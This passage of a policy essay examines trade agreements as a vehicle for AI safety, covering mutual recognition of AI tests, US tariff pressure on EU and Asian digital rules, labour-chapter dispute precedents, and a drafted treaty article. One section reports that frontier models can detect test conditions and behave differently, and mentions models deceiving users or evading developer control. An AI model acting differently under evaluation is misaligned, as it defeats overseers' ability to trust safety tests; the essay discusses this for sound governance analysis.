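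The schedule is tight. Duties for this kind of system start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws start on 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. If Canada and the EU signed an agreement in December 2026 with an 18-month trial period, the shortest in the 1998 agreement, the laboratory could not start until June 2028. Until then, it could work as a subcontractor for a notified body in Europe, which would remain responsible for the result.

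Foreign laboratories would also have fewer customers than Article 39 might suggest. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers of most listed high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and education, assess their own systems. Developers of biometric systems can do so too if they fully apply the official European standards. Those standards are late, so more biometric companies may need an outside assessor at first.

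Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's national accreditation body, also question whether procedures designed for ordinary products suit the risks of AI. If their doubts are justified, a recognition agreement could spread certificates that are not very informative even in the country that issued them.

Article 39 does not cover frontier safety tests, meaning tests of the most advanced general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. The Commission supervises those models itself, without notified bodies. It may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, so it could perhaps use a foreign specialist. But it has no duty to accept a certificate from a foreign AI safety institute, and a mutual recognition agreement for such certificates would need its own legal basis.

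### Why frontier safety tests are harder to recognise

Even a very good laboratory cannot yet offer the same assurance about a frontier AI model as it can about a kettle. To test a kettle, a laboratory applies a set voltage, measures how much current leaks out and compares the result with a limit. A second laboratory with a calibrated meter should get nearly the same number, and other kettles from the same production line should behave similarly. A foreign regulator can therefore accept the certificate if it trusts the laboratory and its equipment.

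Testing methods change too quickly for a treaty to list them. A test stops being useful once new models can answer nearly all its questions, and researchers keep finding better ways to bring out a model's abilities. Faveri and colleagues list rapid obsolescence among the main obstacles to compatible AI rules. Slower changes have broken recognition agreements before, as when the annex on recreational boats stopped working in 2006 after the EU added rules on noise and emissions. An AI agreement would need a technical committee that could replace a test without renegotiating the treaty.

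Developers retrain models, connect them to new tools and adjust their filters after release, which can make an old test result misleading. A useful certificate would identify the exact version and settings the laboratory tested, and state which changes require a new test. The AI Act partly addresses this for high-risk systems. A developer needs no new assessment for changes that it planned and described in the original assessment.

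Results also depend on how testers prompt the model and on how much time, skill and money they use. One laboratory might ask a model once for help with a cyberattack, receive a refusal and report no danger. Another might try thousands of prompts, give the model hacking tools, let it work for days and find that it can carry out the attack. Both could be reporting honestly. The less effort testers make to find a dangerous ability, the weaker their evidence that the model lacks it, and a certificate marked "pass" doesn't show how much effort they made.

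Laboratories could publish their test questions so that others could check the work, but developers might then train models on them. Some questions about weapons are too dangerous to publish. A foreign regulator may therefore have to accept a result without seeing the full test.

The hardest problem is that some models behave differently when they detect signs of a test. In 2025 researchers found that leading models could often distinguish test conversations from real ones, and some models' written reasoning included remarks that the situation looked like a test. Training can teach a model to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, whereas engineers programmed Volkswagen's diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. Two competent laboratories could therefore agree on a result that doesn't describe how the model behaves in ordinary use.

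Checking a laboratory's accreditation would not solve this problem, because the laboratory may have done everything correctly. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, study the model's internal workings and compare its test behaviour with records of real use. These methods help, but none is reliable enough yet for a government to promise in a treaty that it will accept the result. The problem matters most for tests of a model's tendencies, such as whether it tries to deceive its users, and less when a model succeeds at a dangerous task, since success shows that it has the ability.

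### The case for starting now

Governments could reasonably wait until the tests are better, since a weak certificate does more harm when ten countries accept it than when one does, and developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient laboratory. But regulators need years to build confidence in each other, and most of that work doesn't require finished tests. If governments wait for a mature science of AI testing before they begin, they may need another five or ten years before they can rely on each other's results.

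Starting early could also prevent some of the problems that held back the 1998 agreement. OSHA and the FDA had long-established procedures and were unwilling to change them for a trade agreement. Most AI testing bodies are only a few years old and can still choose common terms, report formats and security rules fairly easily, before national laws and budgets make their differences hard to change.

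Policy researchers and politicians have proposed steps in this direction. In *Toward international cooperation on foundational AI models*, Meltzer (2023) suggested that governments use trade agreements to develop mutual recognition of AI audits and conformity assessments. His report for the Brookings Institution acknowledges financial support from IBM and Google.org, and large technology companies would benefit from fewer repeated audits. These interests don't make the proposal wrong, but they are a reason to ensure that recognition reduces repeated testing without making the tests less thorough.

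In *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* (2026), the European Parliament asks for structured cooperation between regulators, joint investment in testing capacity, and provisions on AI cooperation in all future EU digital trade agreements. The resolution, adopted in May, does not bind the Commission. Parliament also supports a smaller coalition of like-minded partners that could move faster than the rest of the world. Many leading developers are American, but such a coalition could make progress without the United States because an agreement could let a Canadian laboratory test an American model for both the Canadian and European markets.

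The best first step would be for two or more institutes to test the same version of a model separately and then work out why their results differ. Members of the international network already run joint exercises, and a trade agreement could make these exercises a yearly requirement, pay for poorer countries to take part, and protect the confidential information institutes need to share. The agreement would not have to require anyone to accept the results.

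After several rounds, governments could start to recognise the parts of the work that had proved reliable. They might begin with a laboratory's security and competence, then accept the tests on which different teams consistently agreed. Faveri and colleagues' plan for governments follows a similar order, with verification systems in the third and fourth years and cross-border integration between the fourth and fifth.

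The arrangement on drug plants is a better template for AI testing than the original 1998 text. The FDA recognised national authorities in stages, mostly in small groups, as it confirmed they were capable, and both sides kept the right to inspect for themselves. An AI agreement could likewise start with a few institutes and one kind of test, let recognition expire unless the parties renewed it, and allow any government to retest a model it was worried about.

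## How has trade pressure been used against AI regulation?

Regulators may take years to decide whether they trust each other's tests, but a government with enough economic power can demand that other countries accept its own. Since 2025 the United States has used tariffs to press other countries to change their technology rules. Most of its demands concern digital taxes and competition law, and few mention AI. But some of the promises it has obtained would limit how its partners regulate products that contain AI.

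### The tools of pressure

A tariff threat is the fastest tool, and it can work before anyone pays the tariff. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, a tax on the revenue of large online companies. Canada dropped the tax two days later.

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, a slower tool, lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) investigate a foreign practice on its own initiative or after a private petition. If USTR finds that the practice is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens American commerce, it can impose tariffs or restrict foreign services without waiting for a WTO ruling. USTR's *Section 301 Investigations* lists a petition about Korea's treatment of the online retailer Coupang and a case against Brazil that covers digital trade along with ethanol, corruption and illegal deforestation.

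Retaliation under Section 301 can extend beyond the sector where the dispute began. In *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, 冯 (2026) quotes a trade consultant who warned that European exporters with no connection to technology could face retaliation over EU rules on American platforms.

USTR also publishes an annual list of foreign trade barriers, the National Trade Estimate. Companies and industry associations send in complaints about foreign laws, and USTR decides which to include. An entry has no legal effect, but it shows other governments what the United States may demand next, and it can lead to a Section 301 case.

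The United States then writes the concessions it wins into bilateral deals. By August 2026 it had concluded ten "agreements on reciprocal trade", which CCIA, the technology industry association, describes as binding. It also had looser frameworks with the EU, India, Korea and the United Kingdom. CCIA's clause-by-clause comparison of the deals' digital terms is useful, but its members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, which benefit from those terms.

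### What Indonesia and Malaysia promised

Malaysia signed the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) in October 2025, and Indonesia signed the *Indonesia – United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026) in February 2026. Neither mentions AI in its main text. The two are similar, and in both the article on standards matters most for AI in physical products. Under Article 2.2, each country must admit American goods that comply with applicable US or international standards "without additional conformity assessment requirements". If American law lets a manufacturer vouch for its own product, each country must also make it easier for that product to enter.

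An annex to the Indonesian agreement applies the same idea to particular products. Indonesia must accept FDA authorisation as sufficient evidence that an American-made medical device meets Indonesian requirements for sale. For example, if the FDA had cleared an American hospital scanner that uses AI to flag tumours, Indonesia could not require a local trial before the scanner went on sale, even though the AI might perform worse on Indonesian patients if it was trained mostly on American ones. Indonesia could still monitor the scanner afterwards. It must also accept cars built to US federal safety standards without any extra process, which would presumably rule out separate checks on their driving software.

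Indonesia would accept American rules as well as American tests, which goes much further than ordinary mutual recognition. Even Australia and New Zealand do not accept both from each other for gas appliances. The United States does not promise to accept Indonesian rules or tests in return.

Other countries could also challenge the arrangement at the WTO. If Indonesia waived its tests for American scanners but kept them for equivalent Korean ones, Korea could complain that Indonesia had broken the most-favoured-nation rule. Indonesia might have to give every country the same waiver, or argue that the deal counts as a free trade agreement. That argument looks weak, because the United States keeps its extra tariff on most Indonesian goods.

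Article 2.2 covers only goods, so it does not apply to a chatbot that people use online. Other articles do:

- **Discrimination.** Neither country may discriminate against American digital services. A safety law that treats all AI developers alike should be acceptable, but the United States might object to a computing threshold that caught only American models.
- **Data.** Both countries must ensure that companies can transfer data across "trusted borders" with appropriate protection. The agreements do not define a trusted border, which gives regulators some room. A law that kept all medical data for AI training inside the country would still be hard to defend.
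- **Digital taxes.** Both countries give up digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies "in law or in fact". A tax that never mentions nationality could therefore break the promise if its revenue threshold exempted every local company.
- **Customs duties.** Neither country may charge duties on electronic transmissions, which probably include downloaded AI models. They must also support a permanent ban on such duties at the WTO.

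Both agreements also restrict demands for source code and require some alignment with US export controls.

The terms on partners' agreements with other countries are unusual. Each partner must consult the United States before making a new digital trade agreement that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests", a phrase the texts do not define. If a partner makes a new bilateral free trade or preferential economic agreement that jeopardizes those interests, and consultations fail, the United States may end its own deal with that partner and restore its earlier tariff. The United States could use these clauses to object if, for example, Indonesia agreed with the EU to require safety tests for advanced AI models. Indonesia and Malaysia still signed ASEAN's digital agreement in November 2026.

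Malaysia negotiated somewhat better terms than Indonesia:

| Subject | Indonesia | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Digital agreements that threaten essential US interests | Must "communicate" with the United States first | Must "consult" the United States first |
| Services | Must address existing barriers and add no discriminatory ones | Must give the United States whatever it gives other trade partners, except within ASEAN |
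| Right to regulate | No general statement in the digital trade articles | A footnote confirms its right to regulate in the public interest |
| Notice needed to end the deal | 30 days | 180 days |
| Start date | 90 days after both sides confirm they are ready | 60 days after both sides confirm they are ready |

The Malaysian footnote is attached to the ban on discriminating against digital services. It would help Malaysia defend an AI safety law, but it does not clearly cover the article on product tests.

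Some of the other deals include terms that neither Indonesia nor Malaysia accepted. Cambodia agreed that any special competition rules it adopts for digital companies will not "unreasonably or unjustifiably" hold back American trade. CCIA found no such clause in the other nine agreements. Korea made a broader but non-binding pledge that its digital laws, including its rules on online platforms, will not discriminate against American companies.

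### Signed deals and weaker tariff powers

The ten agreements take effect only after each side has completed its domestic procedures and notified the other. In February, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said that the United States and Indonesia would do this "in the coming weeks". In October, Antara News' *Indonesia eyes stronger US trade ties through reciprocal trade deal* (2026) still called their agreement "proposed", so it was probably not yet in force.

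Malaysia's digital minister told parliament in November 2025 that the country's trade deal with the US was non-binding, according to The Sun Daily's *Digital trade deal with US does not affect sovereignty* (2025). The deal's text does not support this, since it uses "shall" throughout. The minister may have meant that Malaysia could leave the deal, or that it had not yet taken effect.

The US Supreme Court weakened the threat behind the deals on 20 February 2026. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, it ruled six to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let a president impose tariffs. Trump had used that law for his country-by-country "reciprocal" tariffs. He announced replacements under other laws the same day, according to *U.S. Supreme Court Invalidates the President’s IEEPA Tariffs* (2026), an article by the American law firm King & Spalding. The first was a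 temporary 10% tariff on most imports.

Under the deals, the United States may bring back the tariff rate set in an executive order of April 2025 if Indonesia or Malaysia makes an agreement that harms essential American interests. But the Court has ruled out the law behind that order as a basis for the tariff, so the United States would need a different one.

In a commentary on the ruling, Brookings noted that the president had lost his fastest way to impose broad tariffs on a country but kept others. Section 301 requires an investigation first, so a sudden threat is now less believable. But tariffs that follow a proper investigation are harder to overturn in court, and the law sets no maximum rate. When the temporary tariff was about to expire in July, USTR replaced it with Section 301 duties of 10% to 12.5% on dozens of economies, on the grounds that those economies did too little to stop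 trade in goods made with forced labour.

Signing a deal does not protect a country from these investigations. In March 2026, USTR opened cases on excess manufacturing capacity against 16 economies, including Indonesia, Malaysia, Cambodia, Taiwan and Bangladesh, which had all concluded agreements (USTR 2026). The agreements allow this because each side keeps the right to impose new tariffs under its own law. In *SCOTUS IEEPA Decision*, the American law firm Cassidy Levy Kent expected that the replacement tariffs could be used to win similar concessions in revised deals. A government that gives up an AI rule to avoid a tariff may therefore face a new tariff anyway.

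### The EU–US joint statement

A joint statement by the EU and the United States on 21 August 2025 set a 15% ceiling on American tariffs for most European goods. Both sides promised to "address unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU confirmed that it would not adopt network usage fees, which would make large online services pay telephone companies for carrying their traffic. They also agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. The statement is a non-binding political framework. It mentions AI in an EU plan to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, but does not mention the AI Act.

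The two sides disagreed over what "unjustified" covered. The European Commission said its digital laws had never been part of the deal and that the EU would keep regulating as it saw fit. Four days after the statement, Trump threatened tariffs on countries with digital taxes, digital services laws or digital markets rules. He claimed these measures were "all designed to harm, or discriminate against, American Technology". ITIF (2026), an American think tank funded partly by technology companies, later quoted his words with approval.

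In November 2025 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told EU ministers that the United States would deal with its steel and aluminium tariffs once the EU had reconsidered its digital rules. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, called this blackmail. The following month USTR threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies, as Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* reports. The companies USTR named included Mistral AI, a French developer and Europe's best-known competitor to the American AI laboratories.

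In April 2026 Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told Congress that Section 301 actions on digital rules were "in draft". According to The Korea Times (2026), he said he wanted "outcomes" from the EU, Australia and Korea rather than tariffs for their own sake. His example was France, which had held off raising its digital services tax to 6%. He also said that the European Commission was talking with the United States, "really for the first time ever", about the Digital Markets Act, which imposes special competition rules on the largest online platforms.

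The talks did not prevent a confrontation. On 23 July the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act for favouring its own services in search results and restricting how app developers could direct users to cheaper offers elsewhere. The next day Trump announced a Section 301 investigation of the EU and promised high tariffs. An announcement alone does not open a case, because USTR must publish a notice and request consultations. The pressure continued into August, when the United States also accused the EU of helping China evade tariffs, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026).

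### Was the AI Act a target?

The main tariff threats were about laws other than AI regulations. Trump's post in August 2025 listed digital taxes, digital services laws and digital markets rules. In June 2026 he threatened a 100% tariff on EU countries planning new digital services taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. The members of Congress who asked for a Section 301 investigation in July named the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, according to The Next Web's *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). When Trump announced the investigation, he complained about fines on Google, Apple, Meta and Amazon, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). Even ITIF's *Trump Administration Is Right to Use Section 301* (2026), which supports the investigation,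 does not mention the AI Act.

The US government opposed parts of the AI Act through ordinary diplomacy. Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission against the code of practice for general-purpose models, which describes how developers can meet the Act's duties on transparency, copyright and safety. The Commission still published the code in July 2025. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, but Meta refused.

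### Why did the EU postpone its high-risk duties?

In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices, by a year or more. Critics have blamed the United States, and the timing gives them some support. In July 2025 a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause. The EU and the US issued their joint statement in August, and in November the Commission proposed a delay. That same month a senior EU official told the Financial Times that the EU had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on changes to the AI Act. The official had little reason to invent this, so American views probably reached the people who wrote the proposal.

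The EU also had its own reasons for a delay, so its talks with the United States do not show that it gave in to US pressure. The European standards for showing compliance were still late. Without them, companies would have had to interpret general legal requirements themselves, and many national authorities weren't ready to check the results. In June 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had already said that she would not rule out a delay if the standards weren't ready. The Commission's original proposal tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards, as one would expect if the delay was meant to solve that problem.

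European politicians and companies were also worried about competitiveness. In September 2024, before Trump won re-election, the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi listed the AI Act among the burdens on European technology companies in a report to the Commission. In July 2025, a few weeks after the Swedish prime minister had asked for a pause, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay. That September, Draghi called for a pause on the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems.

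The EU's changes also do not fit the explanation that it gave in to American pressure. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which affect the leading American developers most and which the US mission had criticised directly. It postponed the high-risk duties, which fall on a much wider group, including European banks, hospitals and makers of machinery. In the month the delay became law, the Commission also fined Google under the law the United States disliked most.

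The evidence of pressure is clearer in the case of Canada's digital tax. Trump explicitly named the tax when he broke off trade talks, and Canada withdrew it within days. The United States made no similar public threat over the high-risk duties. It may have made the delay easier to agree on, since officials who wanted one could present it as a concession at no loss to Europe. But the missing standards and lobbying within Europe would probably have led to a delay without American involvement.

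### Discrimination or deregulation?

The US government argues that foreign digital rules are written to burden American companies but not their competitors. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) makes this argument against the Digital Markets Act, contending that the EU worked backwards to choose size thresholds that would overwhelmingly catch American firms. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that the EU's fines on Google alone came to more than 2% of the EU budget, more than many member states contribute.

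Most of the platforms covered by the Digital Markets Act are American, but almost any size threshold would have that result because most of the largest platforms in Europe are American. Trump's claim that such rules give China's largest technology companies "a complete pass" is wrong about this law, since the Commission has applied it to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, from the start. The charge of discrimination is even weaker against the AI Act's high-risk duties, which apply equally to German and American makers of hiring software.

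Critics reply that the United States is using tariffs to pressure other countries into deregulating. It imposed the tariffs itself, then offered to lower them if those countries accepted limits on how they regulate. Indonesia is in a weak position to refuse, because it exported $31 billion of goods to the United States in 2025. Under the deal, a 19% tariff would still apply to most of its exports there.

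Supporters of the deals can point out that partner governments chose to sign them. Accepting American approvals could also help Indonesian patients. The FDA has more experience with medical AI than most regulators, and a country with few specialists may gain more from the FDA's reviews than from a slow national test. Indonesia's trade minister said the deal would give businesses more certainty and better access to the American market.

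The critics have the better argument about AI in physical products, because the partners have promised to accept American standards as they change. If the United States later allowed manufacturers to certify their own household robots, Indonesia would have to work towards accepting those certificates even if its own experts thought them worthless. Indonesia would have no neutral panel to turn to, and the United States could respond to a refusal with tariffs.

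A narrow exception would reduce this risk. The Indonesian agreement already has one for medicines, under which Indonesia may require a new authorisation for an American drug if it finds a significant problem with safety, effectiveness or quality. Other governments negotiating with the United States could ask for the same right over any product that depends on AI, to be used before the product goes on sale.

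## Could a trade agreement contain enforceable AI safety commitments?

Some trade agreements already have labour and environment chapters, with enforceable promises about how a government protects workers and forests at home. These chapters are the closest precedent for an AI safety commitment because they require a government to control domestic companies rather than admit foreign goods. Governments have tested the labour chapters in disputes, with very different results.

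### Guatemala and the need to prove an effect on trade

The trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic (CAFTA-DR) forbids each government from repeatedly failing to enforce its labour laws "in a manner affecting trade". Unions complained about Guatemala in 2008, and the United States requested a panel in 2011. According to the International Labor Rights Forum's *Wrong Turn for Workers' Rights*, this was the first labour case the United States had taken to dispute settlement under a trade agreement. The ruling came in June 2017, nine years after the complaint.

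The CAFTA-DR arbitral panel's *Final Report of the Panel* (2017) accepted much of the American evidence. It found that Guatemala had failed to enforce court orders requiring employers to reinstate and compensate 74 workers dismissed during union campaigns at eight worksites.

The United States still lost because the panel was not satisfied that these failures formed a course of inaction that affected trade. The panel held that a failure affects trade only if it gives a competitive advantage to an employer engaged in trade between the parties. The United States did not need to show intent, produce company accounts or calculate the exact advantage, but a failure could be too brief, too local or too small to count.

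The panel also rejected a second claim, about poor labour inspections, because the evidence did not show a repeated problem. Managers at Fribo, a clothing factory, had obstructed inspectors in September 2007 and the labour ministry had done nothing about it, but the panel treated this as a single lapse. Some other allegations rested on uncorroborated witness statements with little detail. If an AI treaty copied the CAFTA-DR wording, a government that let one developer skip one safety test would probably not breach it, however dangerous the model was.

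### Korea and a ruling without sanctions

In their free trade agreement, the EU and Korea "commit to respecting, promoting and realising" basic labour rights, including the freedom to form unions. IISD's *The “trade-related” conundrum of the EU–Korea FTA Expert Panel* (2021) reports that a panel of experts found Korea in breach in January 2021. The panel rejected Korea's argument that the EU must show a link to trade, because the commitment did not mention one.

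The panel could also rely on an existing body of law. *Enforceable social clauses in trade agreements with bite* explains that the panel used the standards of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, as interpreted by the UN's supervisory bodies. These standards made freedom of association specific enough to judge. Korea did better on a weaker commitment to keep working towards ratifying the main ILO conventions. The panel wanted continuing and substantial efforts, but did not find that Korea's had fallen short.

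The agreement keeps labour complaints out of its main dispute system, so the EU could not raise tariffs. Korea only had to make its best efforts to follow the panel's advice. It nevertheless ratified three ILO conventions and amended its trade union law, according to *The EU-Korea Labour Dispute*. The EU's trade commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, said the ruling showed that a cooperative approach works, according to EU Reporter. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, drew the opposite conclusion in *Korea trade breach shows need for EU sanctions over labour violations*, complaining that Korea had made little progress in the decade since signing the agreement.

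Korea's response suggests that a clear ruling can work without sanctions when a government cares about its reputation and the change has some support at home. A government protecting its leading AI company might have neither reason to comply.

### Mexico and penalties for single workplaces

The US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) has a faster procedure for single workplaces, the rapid response mechanism. If the United States believes a Mexican plant is denying workers the right to organise or bargain collectively, it asks Mexico to review the plant. The two governments can then agree on a plan to fix the problem, or a panel of labour experts can check the facts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA* (2026), a plant found in breach may face tariffs or penalties on its goods, and a repeat offender may have its goods blocked at the border.

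The United States had used the mechanism about 40 times by August 2026, and six of those cases involved a panel. Its use grew from two cases in 2021 to 13 in 2024, according to Opportimes' *The United States increases surveillance of labor reform in Mexico* (2025). The American Economic Liberties Project's *First Comprehensive Review of USMCA Labor Cases Shows Tool Delivered Wins* found that nearly two-thirds of the cases concluded by mid-2025 led to the reinstatement of workers fired for union activity. In the same publication, a United Steelworkers official said the mechanism had helped in some places but had not changed conditions in Mexico overall.

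The United States can apply pressure before anyone rules on the case by suspending the final settlement of customs duties on a plant's goods, which leaves importers unsure what they will owe. It lifted such a suspension in August 2026 for a car-parts plant in León, after the owner promised to stay neutral between unions and to respect the rights of minority unions (USTR's *United States Announces Successful Resolution of Rapid Response Labor Mechanism Matter* (2026)).

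The USMCA's Rapid Response Labor Mechanism applies almost entirely to workplaces in Mexico. Mexico can complain about an American workplace only if the US National Labor Relations Board has already issued an order that covers it, and Mexico has never made such a complaint. Brookings' *Assessing the USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism in Mexico* (2026) describes the United States as not subject to the mechanism.

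The mechanism's future is also uncertain. In July 2026 the United States refused to renew USMCA in its current form for another 16 years, so the agreement will expire in 2036 unless the parties agree otherwise. The mechanism was under negotiation in October but had not changed, according to ICPA's *Labor* (2026).

Environmental rules can work similarly. The US–Peru trade agreement lets the United States ask Peru to check whether a particular timber shipment was legal. In 2017 the United States used the agreement to block one Peruvian exporter's timber for up to three years.

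### Why some duties were enforceable

A panel needs a duty specific enough to apply. In the Korean case, the panel could use the ILO's detailed standards to interpret freedom of association, but a promise to keep making efforts was hard to breach. A clause requiring "responsible" AI would also be hard to breach, because no body of rulings establishes what the term requires.

The complaining government also needs evidence, and collecting it costs money. When Congress approved USMCA, it set aside $30 million over eight years to monitor labour commitments, partly by posting labour attachés in Mexico. It set aside another $180 million to help Mexico carry out its reforms. Dismissed workers and their unions can also provide evidence, because they know what happened inside a factory and have a reason to report it.

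USMCA's negotiators responded to the Guatemalan case by having panels in ordinary labour disputes presume that a failure to enforce labour law affects trade, unless the accused government proves otherwise. The rapid response mechanism requires only that a plant's goods or services cross the border or compete with those of the other country.

A penalty is most useful when it is quick and falls on whoever can fix the problem. A factory owner who faces tariffs on the factory's goods can reinstate a worker the next day. Sanctions on a whole country take longer to approve and hurt exporters who did nothing wrong.

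### An illustrative article on AI safety

The draft below is the author's own illustration, and no government has proposed it. It assumes that each party has a public authority responsible for AI safety.

1. **Law.** Each party shall keep in force, and shall enforce, a law that applies paragraphs 2 and 3 to every developer of a covered model in its territory. Annex A defines covered models.
2. **Incidents.** Each party shall require developers to report a serious incident to its safety authority within 72 hours. The authority shall inform the other parties within a further 48 hours. An incident is serious if a covered model contributes to a death or to a successful attack on an essential service, if it evades its developer's control, or if someone steals its weights.
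3. **Tests.** Each party shall forbid developers to release a covered model until an independent body has tested it for the dangers listed in Annex B and the safety authority has published a reasoned decision on the results.
4. **Proof.** A complaining party need not show an effect on trade or investment, or more than one breach.
5. **Evidence.** Each party shall provide test reports and incident records within 30 days of another party's request. The other party shall keep them confidential. If a party withholds them without good reason, a panel may presume that they support the complaint.
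6. **Remedy.** If a party has not corrected a breach within 60 days of a panel's ruling, the complaining party may bar the model concerned from its market. If the law itself is missing or unenforced, it may suspend tariff benefits up to the limit in Annex C.
7. **Updates.** A committee of the parties' safety authorities may amend Annexes A and B. An amendment takes effect after 60 days unless a third of the parties object.

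Paragraph 4 removes the need to prove trade effects for all three duties. They do less evenly on the other conditions.

| Duty | Is it clear? | Can another government get evidence? | Is the remedy usable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safety law in force | Yes, though enforcement is harder to judge than the text | Yes, because laws are public | Yes, through tariffs |
| Report serious incidents | Mostly, though "contributes to" invites argument | Only if someone reveals the incident | Partly, because the harm has already happened |
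| Test before release | Yes on whether a test took place, no on whether it was good enough | Yes, from the test report | Yes for online models, hardly at all for published weights |

The duty to have a law is the easiest to enforce. A government that corrects a mistake within 60 days faces no penalty, which partly answers the objection governments may raise that paragraph 4 turns every official's mistake into a breach. CAFTA-DR also excused a government that had made a reasonable choice about how to use its resources. The panel in the Guatemala case required the accused government to prove this, because a foreign government rarely sees how such choices are made. An AI article could include the same excuse, but not for a complete failure to test a model.

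Incident reports are harder to enforce because a developer can hide an incident that nobody outside the company has noticed. Its employees are the most likely to know, so the article would work better if it also protected whistleblowers and let them complain directly to any party's authority. The presumption in paragraph 5 follows the Guatemalan panel's reasoning about Fribo. The panel expected that if the ministry had acted against the factory, Guatemala could easily have shown it. A safety authority that received a report should likewise be able to produce it.

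A panel of trade lawyers could confirm that a test took place, but not decide whether the model was safe. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute sees no reliable proof that current safety methods will work for more powerful systems. A worrying result can also be hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that answers biology questions well may not be able to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti wants tests whose results would persuade policymakers to act, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make one with the model's help. Annex B should therefore state which results must stop a release.

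Some treaty proposals would require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe. This duty would be easier for a panel to apply, since a developer with no evidence would clearly have failed to meet it. But if nobody can yet produce convincing evidence for the most powerful models, the duty would amount to a ban on them. Such a ban may be defensible, but governments should adopt it openly rather than discover during a dispute that they have agreed to one.

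The remedy in paragraph 6 also has gaps. It comes too late if the model's weights have already been published, and barring a model from one market does not stop a criminal elsewhere from using it against people in that market. The testing duty starts at release, so it would not cover a dangerous model that a developer uses only internally. Covering such models would require a duty to test before internal use, which other governments would find much harder to check.

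### The case for using trade agreements

Trade agreements already have committees, dispute procedures and officials who know how to run them. A separate AI treaty would have to create all of these. Trade bodies would still need AI specialists, as the USMCA mechanism needs labour experts, but adding specialists to an existing body is usually easier than creating a new one.

Trade talks also let governments exchange commitments on one subject for concessions on another. A country with no large AI developers may see little benefit in setting up an AI testing authority, but it might agree to do so in return for lower tariffs on its fruit or clothing. Under USMCA, Mexico committed to protect secret union votes and set up independent labour courts, and the same agreement secured its access to its largest export market. Talks about AI alone would offer fewer such exchanges.

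A binding commitment in a trade agreement is harder to abandon than a summit declaration. A new government that disliked the safety article could not easily drop it without withdrawing from the whole agreement, and exporters in every sector would have reason to oppose withdrawal.

In *How can governments tap on trade agreements to drive AI safety*, Sutthivana, Anukoonwattaka and Duval call trade agreements a promising way for governments to cooperate on AI safety. The three, who work on trade for the UN's regional commission for Asia and the Pacific, also acknowledge that few countries take part. In January 2025 only 2.5% of trade agreements mentioned AI, and the poorest countries were almost entirely absent, partly because many lack the necessary expertise.

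### The case against

Trade negotiators' main job is to win better access for their country's exporters. Bargaining across subjects lets them offer tariff cuts in exchange for a safety duty, but it also creates a risk that they will give up the duty to get lower tariffs on cars. Large AI companies are important exporters and will lobby for weak definitions and long deadlines.

Legislatures can demand stronger commitments than governments have negotiated. After the United States, Mexico and Canada signed USMCA, members of the US House of Representatives demanded stronger labour rules. In 2019 the House members and the Trump administration agreed on changes that included the rapid response mechanism. Labour unions had spent decades building support for such demands. AI safety groups are newer and have fewer members, so a legislature might not push as hard for their demands.

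Secrecy is a more practical problem, because governments usually keep draft trade texts confidential to protect their bargaining positions. ASEAN signed its digital agreement before publishing it. A mistake in the definition of a covered model could exempt the most dangerous systems, and outside researchers might not see it until governments had finished negotiating. Negotiators could publish the safety article for comment while keeping their tariff offers secret, since its technical definitions reveal little about the tariffs they would accept.

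Trade agreements are also slow to change. Some proposals for AI treaties would have governments meet at least once a year to revise the computing threshold, because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computing power. Paragraph 7 of the draft lets safety authorities amend the annexes without renegotiating the treaty. But some parliaments may refuse to let a committee of officials extend a binding duty, and companies would probably challenge the first change that affected them.

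The most serious objection is that the United States and China, where most leading developers are based, have no free trade agreement. The two countries have set up a Board of Trade, but it appears to be for "non-sensitive goods" and to leave out AI and advanced chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. Some Chinese experts prefer another forum. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the World Internet Conference, a China-based body whose contributors include Alibaba and Tencent staff, proposes a system centred on the United Nations.

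The labour precedents are less encouraging because they involved the United States acting against Guatemala and Mexico, which depended on its market. With AI, smaller countries would often need to enforce duties against the United States, and few would risk American retaliation over a missing test report. A safety article between the United States and a small partner could therefore end up constraining only the partner, even if it formally applied to both.

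An agreement among middle-sized economies would be more balanced. It would cover fewer frontier developers, but its members could build competent authorities and test a procedure that the larger powers might later join. That is a reasonable aim for trade agreements now, as long as nobody treats it as a way to control the most dangerous models.

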